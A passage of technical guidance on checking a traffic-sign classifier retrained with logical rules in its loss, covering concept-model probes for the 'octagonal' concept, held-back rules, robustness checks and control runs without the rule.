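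Passing a rule is weaker evidence if the rule was part of the loss, because training adjusted the weights to satisfy it. In the product-logic example, the value of "octagonal" fell from 0.80 to 0.39, so at a threshold of 0.5 the rule would hold for that sign whatever the classifier's output. A tester can detect this by comparing how often the concept models recognise real stop signs as octagonal before and after retraining.

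If this share has fallen, the tester can train new concept models on the retrained network, using pictures that were not used in the repair. These should include grey octagons and red circles to reveal any swap of the two concepts. If the new models find octagons well, the concept has only moved to another direction. If they also find octagons poorly, while other concepts are still easy to find, retraining has probably damaged the octagon concept.

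Testers should also keep some rules out of training. "Not octagonal implies not a stop sign" is a useful rule to hold back because a network can break it while obeying the stop-sign rule. "If a sign is not a stop sign, it is not both red and octagonal" would be useless because it restates the stop-sign rule and, with strong implication, always has the same truth value.

The attack in the new robustness test should not use the training loss, and a verifier should check at least a sample of the images. Proofs and accuracy figures for the old weights don't apply to the new ones, including accuracy figures for small groups such as half-hidden pedestrians at night.

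To test whether the rule itself helped, the maker can train a second set of networks with the same new data and the same number of steps, but without the rule in the loss. Each kind needs several runs, because QLL's results varied so much between runs. If both sets improve equally, the added data or the longer training explains the improvement, and the maker can leave the rule out of the loss and keep it as an independent check.
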